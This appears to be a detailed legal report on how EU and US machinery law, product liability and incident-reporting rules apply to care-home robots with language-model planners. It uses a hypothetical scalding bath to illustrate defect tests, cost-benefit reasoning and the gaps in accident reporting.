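Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act. A high-risk system that complies with them is presumed to meet the machinery requirements for high-risk AI. The presumption covers only those requirements, so a manufacturer would still have to show separately that the protective stop works in time. It will also have little effect at first, because the delegated acts that will contain most of those requirements do not exist yet.

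The Machinery Regulation starts to apply 560 days before the deadline for the delegated acts. The care-home fleet would work about 3.1 million hours in that time. At one hazardous event per million plans, it would have about 61 such events. Its planner would be replaced five times at the recent pace of releases. Moving machinery to Section B did not cause this wait, since the omnibus also postponed the direct rules for AI in other products to 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

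Machinery manufacturers wanted the change because they feared having to satisfy two laws for one safety system. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives the example of an anti-collision device, which would have been subject to both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. Under the new arrangement, its manufacturer should not need two conformity assessments. About 98% of companies in the sector are small or medium-sized, so duplicated paperwork is a burden. A single assessment also makes technical sense, because whether a detector is good enough depends on how fast the robot moves and how quickly it can stop.

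Trade unions have objected to the omnibus as deregulation that weakens protection for workers. Their concern has some merit for machinery, because the omnibus replaces rules already in law with requirements that the Commission has yet to write. The delegated acts that set these requirements must give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, which limits how far the Commission can weaken the rules. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, says the aim is to reorganise the obligations without eliminating them, but notes that the effect will depend on the content of the delegated acts.

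The dispute changes very little for a planner with no safety function. Such a planner in a self-assessed robot was not high-risk before the omnibus and still is not. The delegated acts will cover only high-risk AI, so even strict ones would not apply to it unless the Commission also changes Annex I.

### Standards in preparation and the dispute over guards

Committees have to check about 800 EU standards harmonised under the old machinery directive against the new Regulation. By April 2026 they had submitted 665 gap analyses, with more to follow. The Commission plans to cite many of the existing standards again, with restrictions where they do not cover new requirements such as those on AI. A standard may therefore still give a robot manufacturer a presumption of conformity for guards and stops, but not for a learned detector.

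EUROGIP reported in August that harmonised standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation were not yet available, although the regulation's essential requirements apply even without them. Cybersecurity standards are further along. EN 50742, a draft on protection against corruption, finished its public inquiry in February 2026, and the standards bodies aimed to publish it in October. It covers deliberate and accidental interference with software or hardware, so it does not cover a planner's ordinary mistakes.

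According to IBF Solutions, the draft revision of ISO 12100 covers unintended self-developing AI behaviour in its section on risk assessment, which would fill part of the gap. At the April meeting, however, France argued that the draft conflicts with the Machinery Regulation because it allows alternatives where fixed guards and interlocking guards are impractical. An interlocking guard is a movable one, such as a gate, that stops the machine when someone opens it.

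France's case is strongest for parts that transmit movement, such as gears and belts, because the Regulation requires guards for them. For parts that do the machine's work, the Regulation also permits protective devices such as scanners. But if an operator needs access to some of these parts while the machine runs, it requires guards on the sections that nobody needs to reach. Some participants thought that physical guards should not be the only acceptable solution, while others stressed the Regulation's aim of preventing mechanical injuries. The group broadly agreed that the draft needed improvement.

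A manufacturer can enclose the gears in a care robot's elbow, but it cannot fence off a hand that has to hold a resident's arm. A strict rule in favour of guards would make the hand almost unusable, while a loose rule might let manufacturers replace a reliable cover with a detector that sometimes misses people. The standard could reasonably require guards wherever the robot can work with them, and strong evidence for any detector that replaces one.

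### The United States

The United States has no general system for approving machines before sale, and manufacturers do not have to declare that a robot meets a set of essential requirements. Separate laws protect workers and consumers, mostly after a product is in use. Some care robots may count as medical devices, which have their own rules and sometimes need review before sale.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates most private workplaces. It has no standard for robots, although its general rules on guarding machines and isolating their power apply. Where no specific standard fits, OSHA can use the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that cause, or are likely to cause, death or serious physical harm. To prove a violation, OSHA has to show that the hazard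 existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause such harm, and that there was a feasible way to reduce it.

The clause puts the duty on the care home as an employer, not on the robot's manufacturer, and it protects the nurse but not the resident. It also works better for familiar hazards than for new ones. An arm that can crush a hand is a recognised hazard, but a robot that puts a full kettle on someone's lap may not be recognised as one until it has happened somewhere. The maximum fine for a serious violation was $16,550 in 2025, about 4% of the average loss from one hazardous event in the care-home fleet.

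ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 is the US national standard for industrial robots and adopts the 2025 edition of ISO 10218. Following it is voluntary and, unlike following an EU harmonised standard, creates no legal presumption of conformity. OSHA can still use it as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard and knows how to reduce it, so a factory that ignores the standard takes a legal risk. Like ISO 10218, it sets no limit on a planner's errors and does not cover care homes.

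The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees products that consumers use at home, in schools and elsewhere. It can seek a recall if a defect creates a substantial risk of injury, and it can set mandatory safety standards to prevent an unreasonable risk. Before setting a standard, it generally has to find that voluntary standards are inadequate or that too few manufacturers follow them. It also has to find that the standard's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs. A requirement to fit the $10,000 sensor that prevents $8,000 of losses would be harder to justify under this test than under ALARP.

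A robot sold only to care homes may not count as a consumer product. A US care-home resident could then have no protection from either OSHA or the CPSC, and would depend on the rules for care homes and the manufacturer's fear of being sued.

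## Defect: how product liability judges a robot that is safe on average

A resident scalded by the robot can sue its manufacturer, and the result will usually depend on whether the robot was defective. Roughly, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law entitles people to expect. Neither EU nor US law sets a hazard rate below which a product is not defective, so a manufacturer can meet the target of 5×10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour and still lose in court.

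### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, a date that the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved one day earlier. Robots sold earlier stay under the old rules.

Liability is strict, so the claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Software counts as a product whether it runs on the robot or on a distant server, so a language-model planner is a product too. Only people, not companies, can claim, and they can do so for death, injury, loss of private data, and damage to property that they do not use purely for work. Neither a contract nor national law can cap what the manufacturer owes them.

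A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. The court considers the expectations of the public at large, the product's foreseeable uses, and the needs of the group it is meant for. A care-home robot therefore has to be safe for residents who may not pull back from hot water, including when one of them asks for a "toasty" bath, which is a foreseeable request. If the robot is otherwise defective, a warning in the manual does not make it safe.

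A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from something within its control: software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification. It keeps control for as long as it can send updates. If an update in March makes the baths hotter, the manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that the robot was safe when it left the factory in January. Releasing a better planner does not by itself make the old one defective.

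The dispute over "self-evolving" behaviour in machinery law matters less in product liability, because the same test applies to a frozen planner and one that keeps learning. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. For example, if the planner notes that Mrs Jones likes a hotter bath and the robot scalds her a week later, the manufacturer cannot use the note as a defence.

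A manufacturer also has a state-of-the-art defence if the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time could not have revealed the defect, whatever the manufacturer itself knew. This defence looks weak for most planner errors. Even if nobody thought of the word "toasty", a few hundred test requests for warm baths would probably have exposed the fault. The manufacturer could correctly reply that no method finds every wording that causes a planner error, but a court may describe the defect more broadly, as a planner that can scald people and has no mixing valve to stop it.

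### Evidence and presumptions

A resident with a burn cannot see the planner's records. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form. For a planner, that might mean a short account of the request, the plan and the test results instead of a year of raw logs.

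Several presumptions make her case easier, though the manufacturer may rebut each of them.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | Care-home example |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | It withholds the record of the bath |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm | A defect | The robot has no working emergency stop |
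| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use | A defect | The robot fills a bath at 60°C |
| The defect typically causes this kind of damage | A causal link | A burn follows a temperature error |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both | She would have to explain how the planner interpreted "toasty" |

The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes, and running a bath at 60°C seems almost as clear. A robot that brakes hard for a child and spills hot soup is a more difficult case, because the stop worked as designed.

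The presumption about mandatory rules could be powerful in a claim over a planner's error. From January 2027 a resident could argue that the scald itself breaches the Machinery Regulation's rule against hazardous errors in control logic. The manufacturer would point to the Regulation's allowance for the state of the art, but then have to explain why it did not fit a valve.

Repeating the request may prove little. If the planner makes one "toasty" bath in 100 dangerously hot, an expert who asks for 100 has a 37% chance of seeing no dangerously hot bath. The manufacturer could then present 100 safe baths as evidence that nothing is wrong. The record of the original plan is much better evidence, but machinery law does not guarantee that anyone keeps it. A manufacturer without the record will also find it hard to rebut a presumption.

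### Which states have adopted the rules

All 27 member states have to pass national laws implementing the directive by 9 December 2026. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a review by the law firm Reed Smith, lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished by August. Twelve other states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress.

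Germany has since joined the states that are ready. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Austria had only a ministry draft on 4 December. In Sweden a parliamentary committee backed a bill in November, but the bill's proposed starting date is 1 January 2027, more than three weeks late (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026).

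An injured resident generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until her country passes a law to implement it, she has to rely on the old law, which the courts will interpret in line with the directive as far as the wording allows.

The national laws should be nearly identical, but some differences have appeared. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that the Finnish and Swedish drafts drop the word "excessive" from the presumption that applies when a claim is difficult to prove, which could help claimants. Finland's draft also has no state-of-the-art defence, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that Sweden interprets the presumptions as a "de facto" reversal of the burden of proof. These law firms advise companies that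 face such claims, so they may stress the legal risk. Courts have yet to decide how far the presumptions go.

### Three kinds of defect in US law

US product liability is mostly state law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary that many state courts follow, distinguishes three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the manufacturer took all possible care. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. It has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced such a risk and the product is not reasonably safe without them.

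Warnings have decided several cases. In 2023 a Los Angeles jury cleared Tesla after a Model S hit a kerb on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. Jurors said afterwards that Tesla had warned drivers to stay attentive. The manufacturer of a care-home robot would benefit less from such a warning, because a resident in a bathroom is not supervising the robot.

The manufacturer may also have to warn the buyer. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), a patient suffered serious complications after surgery with a da Vinci robot and later died. The jury found for the manufacturer, but the Washington Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the jury should have considered whether the company had warned the hospital as well as the surgeon. Similarly, a manufacturer that warned a nurse about hot baths might still have to warn the care home that bought the robots.

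US courts have not settled whether software is a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court decided that an algorithm for scoring defendants' risk before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a chatbot and a 14-year-old's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the app's design to go ahead. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. A company that rents out a planner from its servers might argue that the planner is not a product, but a robot manufacturer cannot argue this about the robot, which is a physical product.

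For design defects, states use two main tests. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The risk-utility test weighs the danger against the cost and drawbacks of a safer design. California uses both, but in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) its supreme court restricted the consumer-expectation test to cases in which people know from everyday experience how safe the product should be. Most people know that a bath should not scald them, but they have no similar intuition about how hard a robot should brake while carrying a bowl of soup, so a case about the robot's braking would need the risk-utility test.

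### A measure that costs $300 a year

Suppose the care-home fleet has a hazard rate of 10⁻⁶ per robot-hour, and the manufacturer could halve it to 5×10⁻⁷ with an extra sensor that costs $300 per robot per year. At 2,000 hours a year and $400,000 per event, the expected loss without the sensor is

2,000 × 10⁻⁶ × $400,000 = $800 per robot-year.

The sensor would cost $300 a year per robot and reduce each robot's expected annual loss from $800 to $400. Because it would cost less than the loss it prevents, leaving it out counts against the manufacturer. For all 1,000 robots, the sensor would cost $300,000 a year and prevent one hazardous event a year. Judge Learned Hand used the same logic for negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), where a precaution was required if it cost less than the probability of the accident times the loss.

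The result changes as the robot gets safer, because halving a small risk saves less.

| Hazard rate before the measure | Expected loss per robot-year | Loss avoided by halving the rate | Does $300 pay? | Does $100 pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | $800 | $400 | Yes | Yes |
| 7.5×10⁻⁷ | $600 | $300 | Breaks even | Yes |
| 5×10⁻⁷ | $400 | $200 | No | Yes |
| 2×10⁻⁷ | $160 | $80 | No | No |

At the target of 5×10⁻⁷, a manufacturer could defend leaving out a second $300 safety measure but not one that costs $100. The cost-benefit test therefore has no fixed tolerable rate, because its result depends on which safety measures are for sale and what they cost. ALARP would probably require the second $300 measure as well as the $100 one.

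The inputs are open to dispute. If the average loss were $250,000, the first sensor would avoid only $250 in losses, which is less than it costs. The calculation also has to include any harm the sensor causes, such as false alarms that delay residents' medicine. A jury is unlikely to work through the figures this neatly, and the case before it will concern one burned resident rather than the fleet average.

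### Does meeting the target rule out a defect?

Suppose the manufacturer fits the sensor, the fleet reaches 5×10⁻⁷, and a resident still gets burned. The manufacturer could argue that its fleet meets the target, that the target is tolerable, and that nobody is entitled to expect more than tolerable safety. On this argument, the robot had no defect because it was the same as all the others.

Even a correct fleet average may understate the risk in a particular situation. If the fleet's one hazardous event a year always happens in one of the 8,000 "toasty" baths, the risk in such a bath is 1 in 8,000, which is 5,000 times the average of 1 in 40 million. The average is lower because it also counts millions of safely delivered trays. A court that considers foreseeable use and the needs of residents will probably give more weight to the risk in those baths, if somebody has measured it.

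The target also has no legal force, because it comes from a calculation and not from a regulator. Following a recognised standard helps a manufacturer more, but not as much as breaking a safety rule hurts it. Under the *Restatement*, a product that violates a safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risk that the rule addresses, while compliance is only evidence that the product is not defective. Similarly, in EU law a breach creates a presumption of defect, while compliance is one of several relevant circumstances. Compliance gives the manufacturer a full defence only if a legal requirement itself caused the defect.

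States differ in how much weight they give to evidence that a product complied with standards. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), a worker had won $2.5 million after falling through a mobile scaffold. Pennsylvania's supreme court upheld the decision to keep the manufacturer's compliance with industry standards from the jury. By contrast, a Florida appeals court ruled in 2025 that the family in a case about a fatal Autopilot crash could not seek punitive damages, partly because the car met industry and regulatory standards. Texas presumes that a design is not defective if it meets a mandatory federal standard for the risk in question, but no such standard exists for language planners. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the manufacturer of a care robot with full premarket approval as a medical device might avoid many state claims, but getting that approval is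 much more demanding than following ISO 13482.

The most doubtful step is inferring that a product with a tolerable risk is as safe as people are entitled to expect. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), the High Court in London applied the British law implementing the 1985 directive to patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no way to tell which bags were infected. The court still found the infected blood defective, because the public expected clean blood and nobody had told them about the risk. Society had good reason to tolerate that risk, since patients would have died without transfusions, but the patients who caught the virus still received compensation.

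Mark Geistfeld, a US legal scholar, makes a good case for the opposite view in *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017). He argues that a self-driving car should count as reasonably safe in design if testing shows it to be at least twice as safe as conventional cars. A crash by a fully functioning car would then not be enough to show a defect. Otherwise, a manufacturer that prevents thousands of deaths could owe damages for each death that still occurs, which might keep the car off the market.

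Geistfeld's argument suits driving better than bathing someone. Driving often involves choosing between risks, and some crashes would happen with any design, but bathwater never has to be at 60°C. If a cheap valve would have prevented the injury, it is hard to see why a good record elsewhere should excuse leaving it out. For soup, lifting and other tasks with real trade-offs, a low injury rate achieved with every worthwhile safeguard should count heavily in the manufacturer's favour.

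### One bad plan: a flaw in the robot or in the design?

The last part of the manufacturer's defence was that this robot was the same as all the others. That would defeat a manufacturing defect claim if the intended design is just the planner, with its fixed internal numbers and random sampling. The resident would argue that the design also includes a specification, such as "no bath above 43°C", and that the robot departed from it. A manufacturing defect claim is better for her because she would not need to show that a safer design existed.

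A design defect seems the better description. An infected bag of blood or a cracked bottle differs from the others before anyone uses it. Before the request for a bath, the robot that scalded the resident was no different from the other 999, each of which was equally likely to produce the same plan. A different design would have made her safer, but replacing that robot with another from the fleet would not have.

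The choice can decide a case. In 2019 a Tesla left a California highway and hit a tree, killing the driver. The family and the surviving passengers blamed Autopilot. Tesla argued that the driver was at fault and that it was unclear whether Autopilot was on. In 2023 a jury in Riverside, California, found by nine votes to three that the car had no manufacturing defect, and Tesla won.

US courts also allow a jury to infer a defect without knowing which kind it was, if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens because of a defect and the evidence does not point to other causes alone. A malfunction alone was not enough in *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital*, where a da Vinci robot showed error messages during a prostate operation and the surgeons had to finish without it. The patient presented no expert evidence that the robot was defective or that the breakdown had caused his injuries. The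 court dismissed his claim in 2009, and an appeals court agreed in 2010.

EU law has one test for every kind of defect, so the resident does not have to choose which kind to allege. Having identical robots in many homes can hurt the manufacturer. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that pacemakers from a series with an abnormally high risk of failure could count as defective without proof that the particular device had failed. The new directive keeps this idea. If a court finds one version of a planner defective because it runs scalding baths, residents with the same version in other homes could rely on that finding.

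### Safer than a carer, a rival or the previous version?

Positive risk balance depends on comparing the robot with a human carer, but this comparison has no fixed place in product liability. It could influence what the public expects under the EU test. The US design test compares the robot with another design, so a robot that burns half as many people as carers do may still be defective if a $20 valve would have prevented the remaining burns. A human standard of care applies mainly to negligence. Ryan Abbott, another US legal scholar, argued in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) that negligence should replace strict liability once a manufacturer shows that its machine is safer than a reasonable person. Courts have not adopted this proposal as a general rule.

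Courts more often compare a product with its rivals. In *Gee v DePuy* (2018), 312 patients sued over metal hip implants that shed tiny particles. The High Court in London decided that the shedding was not in itself a defect. The patients had to show that the implant was materially more likely to fail early than comparable implants of the time, and they did not prove this.

Robots' accident records would be even harder to compare. Suppose the care-home fleet has one hazardous event a year and a rival fleet of the same size has 0.4. It would take about 16 years to distinguish this difference from chance at two standard deviations, and both companies would have replaced their planners dozens of times by then. A rival's design may be more useful evidence than its accident record, because a competitor that already sells robots with a barcode cabinet has shown that the cabinet is practical.

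Under EU law, a robot is not defective merely because its manufacturer later released a safer version. In US federal courts, a claimant generally cannot use later safety measures to prove a defect, but may use them to show that a safer design was feasible if the manufacturer disputes this. Without such rules, manufacturers would have a reason not to improve their robots, because each improvement could be treated as an admission that the old version was defective. A manufacturer has less protection when a new version of the planner is worse. If version 4 scalds more people than version 3, the manufacturer already had a safer design and could have used it at almost no cost.

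### Does it help to know the error rate?

A manufacturer can use a measured hazard rate as evidence that it took safety seriously and adopted every safety measure worth its cost. But the measurement also proves that the manufacturer knew people would get hurt. In the blood case, the court rejected the state-of-the-art defence because the risk was already known, even though nobody could identify which bags were infected. A manufacturer that has measured a rate of one scalding bath in 8,000 will have the same problem with that defence.

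In the US, such figures can also lead to punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. In *Anderson v. General Motors* (1999), six people were severely burned when their car's fuel tank caught fire in a collision. The jury saw a 1973 memo in which a company engineer put the cost of deaths from fuel fires at $2.40 per car. The jury awarded $4.9 billion, mostly in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to about $1.1 billion. The parties later settled. A jury could react similarly to an internal spreadsheet that puts the cost of residents' injuries at $400 per robot-year.

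In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi tested this reaction on people eligible for jury service. They tended to punish a car company more if it had compared the cost of a safety measure with its benefits, and using a higher value for a human life did not protect the company. This discourages companies from doing the calculation, which is bad because a company that does it is more likely to notice that a $300 sensor is worth buying.

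A manufacturer is still worse off if it does not measure its robot's hazard rate. The EU's state-of-the-art defence does not depend on what the manufacturer knew, and a US jury can treat failure to test as negligence. A manufacturer is in the best position if its records show what it did about each known hazard. A file that records "one scald in 8,000 baths" followed by "valve fitted in May" is far less damaging than one with only the first entry.

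### How the parties share liability

Several companies may have contributed to one scald: the robot manufacturer, the planner's developer, an integrator that adapted the robot for the building, and the care home that employs the staff.

| Party | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Robot manufacturer | Liable for the whole robot, including a planner it built in | Liable for the whole robot |
| Model developer | Liable if the planner itself is defective | Liable if the planner is defective or the developer took a substantial part in fitting it to the robot, provided the court treats it as a product |
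| Integrator | Liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the robot outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it | Often liable for defects in the system it sells |
| Care home | Usually liable only for fault, under national law | Liable to residents for negligence; nurses normally receive workers' compensation |

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, for example in the US or China, the resident can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. This lets her sue a company closer to home.

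Under the directive, every liable company owes the resident the full amount. If her loss is $400,000, she can collect all of it from the robot manufacturer, which may then seek a share from the model developer. The care home's mistakes do not reduce her claim. If a nurse had switched off a temperature alarm, the manufacturer of a defective robot would still have to pay in full, but could try to recover part of it under national law.

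Many US states make each party pay only its own share of the damages, at least in some cases. Suppose a jury awards an injured care home resident $400,000 and assigns 50% of the blame to the robot manufacturer, 30% to the care home and 20% to the model developer. Under this rule, if the developer is bankrupt, the resident loses the developer's $80,000 share.

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how a jury may divide blame between a machine's user and its manufacturer. In 2019 a driver in Florida using Autopilot bent down to look for his phone, and his car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the blame on the driver and 33% on Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million,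 and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Similarly, a nurse's failure to notice that a bath is too hot might reduce the manufacturer's share of the blame without eliminating it.

A model developer in the EU can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the robot's design or from the robot manufacturer's instructions. Google's ban on using its robotics models for safety-critical work could help Google make that argument if a manufacturer relied on the planner to stop the arm. The ban cannot limit what Google owes an injured resident if the model was defective. Small software companies may get a manufacturer to promise not to pursue them for a share of the compensation, but the resident can still claim against them.

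A US nurse injured by a robot at work can collect workers' compensation without proving fault, and in return she normally cannot sue her employer for negligence. She can still sue the robot's manufacturer, which may therefore face the whole claim even when the employer trained its staff badly. After a parts-retrieval machine killed Robert Williams at a Ford plant in Michigan in 1979, his family sued the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries, and a jury awarded them $10 million in 1983.

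An EU resident who sues the care home, for instance for using the robot for a task the manual forbade, usually has to prove fault and gets none of the directive's presumptions. The Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier but withdrew it. It defended the withdrawal in October 2026 after lawmakers called for the proposal's return (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). The centrist parties that support the Commission's president disagree on the question (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). For now, the manufacturer is easier to sue, even when the care home could have prevented the injury more cheaply.

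## Incidents: what must be reported, and what the reports can show

Courts deal with one injury at a time, but estimating a hazard rate requires a count of hazardous events and the number of hours over which they were counted. No EU or US reporting rule for robots requires the number of hours, and most of the rules cover only serious injuries.

### Injuries, near misses and interventions

A near miss is a hazardous event that injures nobody, such as when a resident feels the steam and steps back from a scalding bath. An intervention happens earlier, when the protective layer stops the robot before a dangerous plan puts anyone at risk.

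Suppose one in 10,000 of the care-home planner's plans is dangerous, the layer stops 99% of these, and the rest reach a person. An update then doubles the number of dangerous plans. The last column gives the time needed to see about 20 cases instead of the 10 the old planner would have produced, a difference that chance alone would rarely explain.

| What the manufacturer counts | Per year before the update | Per year after | Time to notice |
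|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 3,960 | 7,920 | 1 day |
| Hazardous events | 40 | 80 | 3 months |
| Deaths | 0.4 | 0.8 | 25 years |

Interventions are therefore the best source of information about a planner, provided that somebody checks the plan behind each one, because most stops have nothing to do with a bad plan. If each of the fleet's 1,000 robots stops ten times a day because a nurse walks past, there are 10,000 such stops a day and only 11 that involve a bad plan.

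Interventions also leave out any plan the layer cannot recognise as dangerous, such as putting a full kettle on a resident's lap. The first warning of such a plan is usually a near miss, which helps only if someone notices and reports it.

### Reporting duties in the EU

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer must "immediately" tell the national authorities about a machine that presents a risk, but only if the manufacturer has reason to believe that the machine does not comply. A scald alone does not trigger a report, so a manufacturer that considers one scald in 8,000 baths to be the state of the art could conclude that it has nothing to report.

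Member states must also send the Commission data on accidents and serious "close calls" every five years. This is the closest EU machinery law comes to collecting near misses. But the duty covers only the categories listed in Annex I and any others whose omission concerns a member state. Annex I does not list robots as such. The next data are due in July 2030. At the recent pace of releases, a manufacturer would replace its planner about 17 times in the five years between deliveries.

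The General Product Safety Regulation is more useful for injuries. The European Commission's *Guidelines for the practical implementation of the Safety Business Gateway* (2025) explain that a manufacturer must report an accident through an online portal "without undue delay" once it knows its product caused one. An accident here means a death or a serious effect on someone's health, whether permanent or temporary. The duty extends to products that have their own EU safety law only where that law has no specific provision with the same aim. The regulation covers products that consumers are likely to use, including as part of a service, so it arguably covers a robot that runs baths for residents.

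A care home has no duty to report under this system and cannot file a report through the portal, so the burn can be reported there only after the manufacturer hears about it. Manufacturers can see only their own notifications, so if one company's robot puts a kettle on someone's lap, its competitors will not learn about it from the portal. A national authority sees only the notifications sent to its own country.

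Under the AI Act's *Article 73*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers of high-risk AI must report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days, or within ten if someone has died. The definition of a serious incident, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), includes a malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health. The word "indirectly" matters for a planner because it never touches anyone itself.

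For machinery, this rule has to come through the delegated acts due by August 2028. The provision, quoted in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, also requires those acts to reflect Article 72, on monitoring AI after sale. The Machinery Regulation also applies in Northern Ireland, and the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) there includes a memorandum in which the UK government expects relatively few machines to meet the high-risk threshold at present. From 2028 a manufacturer might therefore have to report an injury within 15 days if a faulty person detector caused it, but have no such duty if the planner caused it by running a bath at 60°C.

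### Reporting duties in the US

US employers must report a worker's death to OSHA within 8 hours, and a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye within 24 hours. These rules cover only workers, so a care home does not have to report a resident's scald to OSHA.

Companies that make or sell consumer products must tell the CPSC within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests a dangerous defect. They can take up to ten working days to investigate whether they have such information. The duty can apply even if nobody has been hurt, so a near miss could require a report if the robot counts as a consumer product.

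Medical devices have the strictest rule. Their manufacturers must report to the Food and Drug Administration, generally within 30 days, any malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. This includes some near misses. The rule covers a care robot only if the robot is legally a medical device, which has little to do with how dangerous its planner is.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, has gone further for cars. Since 2021 it has ordered companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Under the June 2025 version of the order, they have five days to report the most serious crashes, including any in which someone dies or a pedestrian is hit. For fully automated cars, they must report less serious crashes monthly if the damage exceeds $1,000. The report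 form has a field for the software version.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Manufacturer | A machine that does not comply and presents a risk | Immediately |
| EU General Product Safety Regulation | Manufacturer | Death or serious harm to health | Without undue delay |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of high-risk AI | A serious incident | 15 days, or 10 for a death |
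| OSHA | Employer | A worker's death or severe injury | 8 or 24 hours |
| CPSC | Manufacturer or seller | Signs of a dangerous defect in a consumer product | 24 hours |
| Medical device rules | Manufacturer | Death, serious injury or a dangerous malfunction | 30 days |
| Automated vehicle order | Companies named in the order | A crash with the system on | 5 days, or monthly |

A similar order for robots would be a clear improvement, because it would link each injury to a software version. It would still not produce an injury rate, because the vehicle order does not require companies to report how many miles their cars drove. Without mileage, a company with 3,000 cars looks worse than one with 30 because it has more crashes. Waymo could compare its cars with human drivers only because it knew their mileage.

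### What robot injury statistics count

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths in 26 years. The national census of fatal injuries at work had no code for robots, so Layne searched its short descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided" and read the results. In 32 cases a robot moving under its own power struck the victim, and at least 24 happened during maintenance, often while someone was clearing a jam or cleaning a sensor. Most of the machines appear to have been traditional industrial robots.

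Layne thinks the search probably missed some deaths. ISHN, a trade magazine on workplace safety, reported an earlier government count of 61 deaths from the same census for 1992 to 2015. That is 20 more deaths in two fewer years, so the total depends heavily on what counts as a robot. Keyword searches can also return deaths that robots didn't cause. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for "robot" include an employee who died of natural causes.

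Serious injuries are more common than deaths. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports for 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of these accidents, which mainly resulted in finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots mostly caused leg and foot fractures. The study called for more structured and detailed descriptions in the reports.

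Minor injuries are far more common still. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) found 1,076 claims, or about 54 a year, in a scheme that insures roughly two-thirds of Ohio's workers. The OSHA study found an average of fewer than ten accidents a year across a much larger area. The periods and definitions differ, but a system that records only severe injuries clearly misses most injuries.

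The Ohio claims also show why an injury count should not be treated as a measure of control errors. About a fifth involved overexertion, such as straining one's back while lifting robot parts, and in 19% the robot had no power. Only 12 claims came from healthcare and social assistance.

Claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have helped, which is plausible. But they could not calculate injury rates, because they lacked reliable employee numbers for every company and had no data on robot-hours. Claims could have fallen because robots became safer or because fewer people worked near them. The researchers recommend that injury reports include the robot's model number. For a robot with a language planner, the report would also need to identify the planner, because the same robot model may run a different one four months later.

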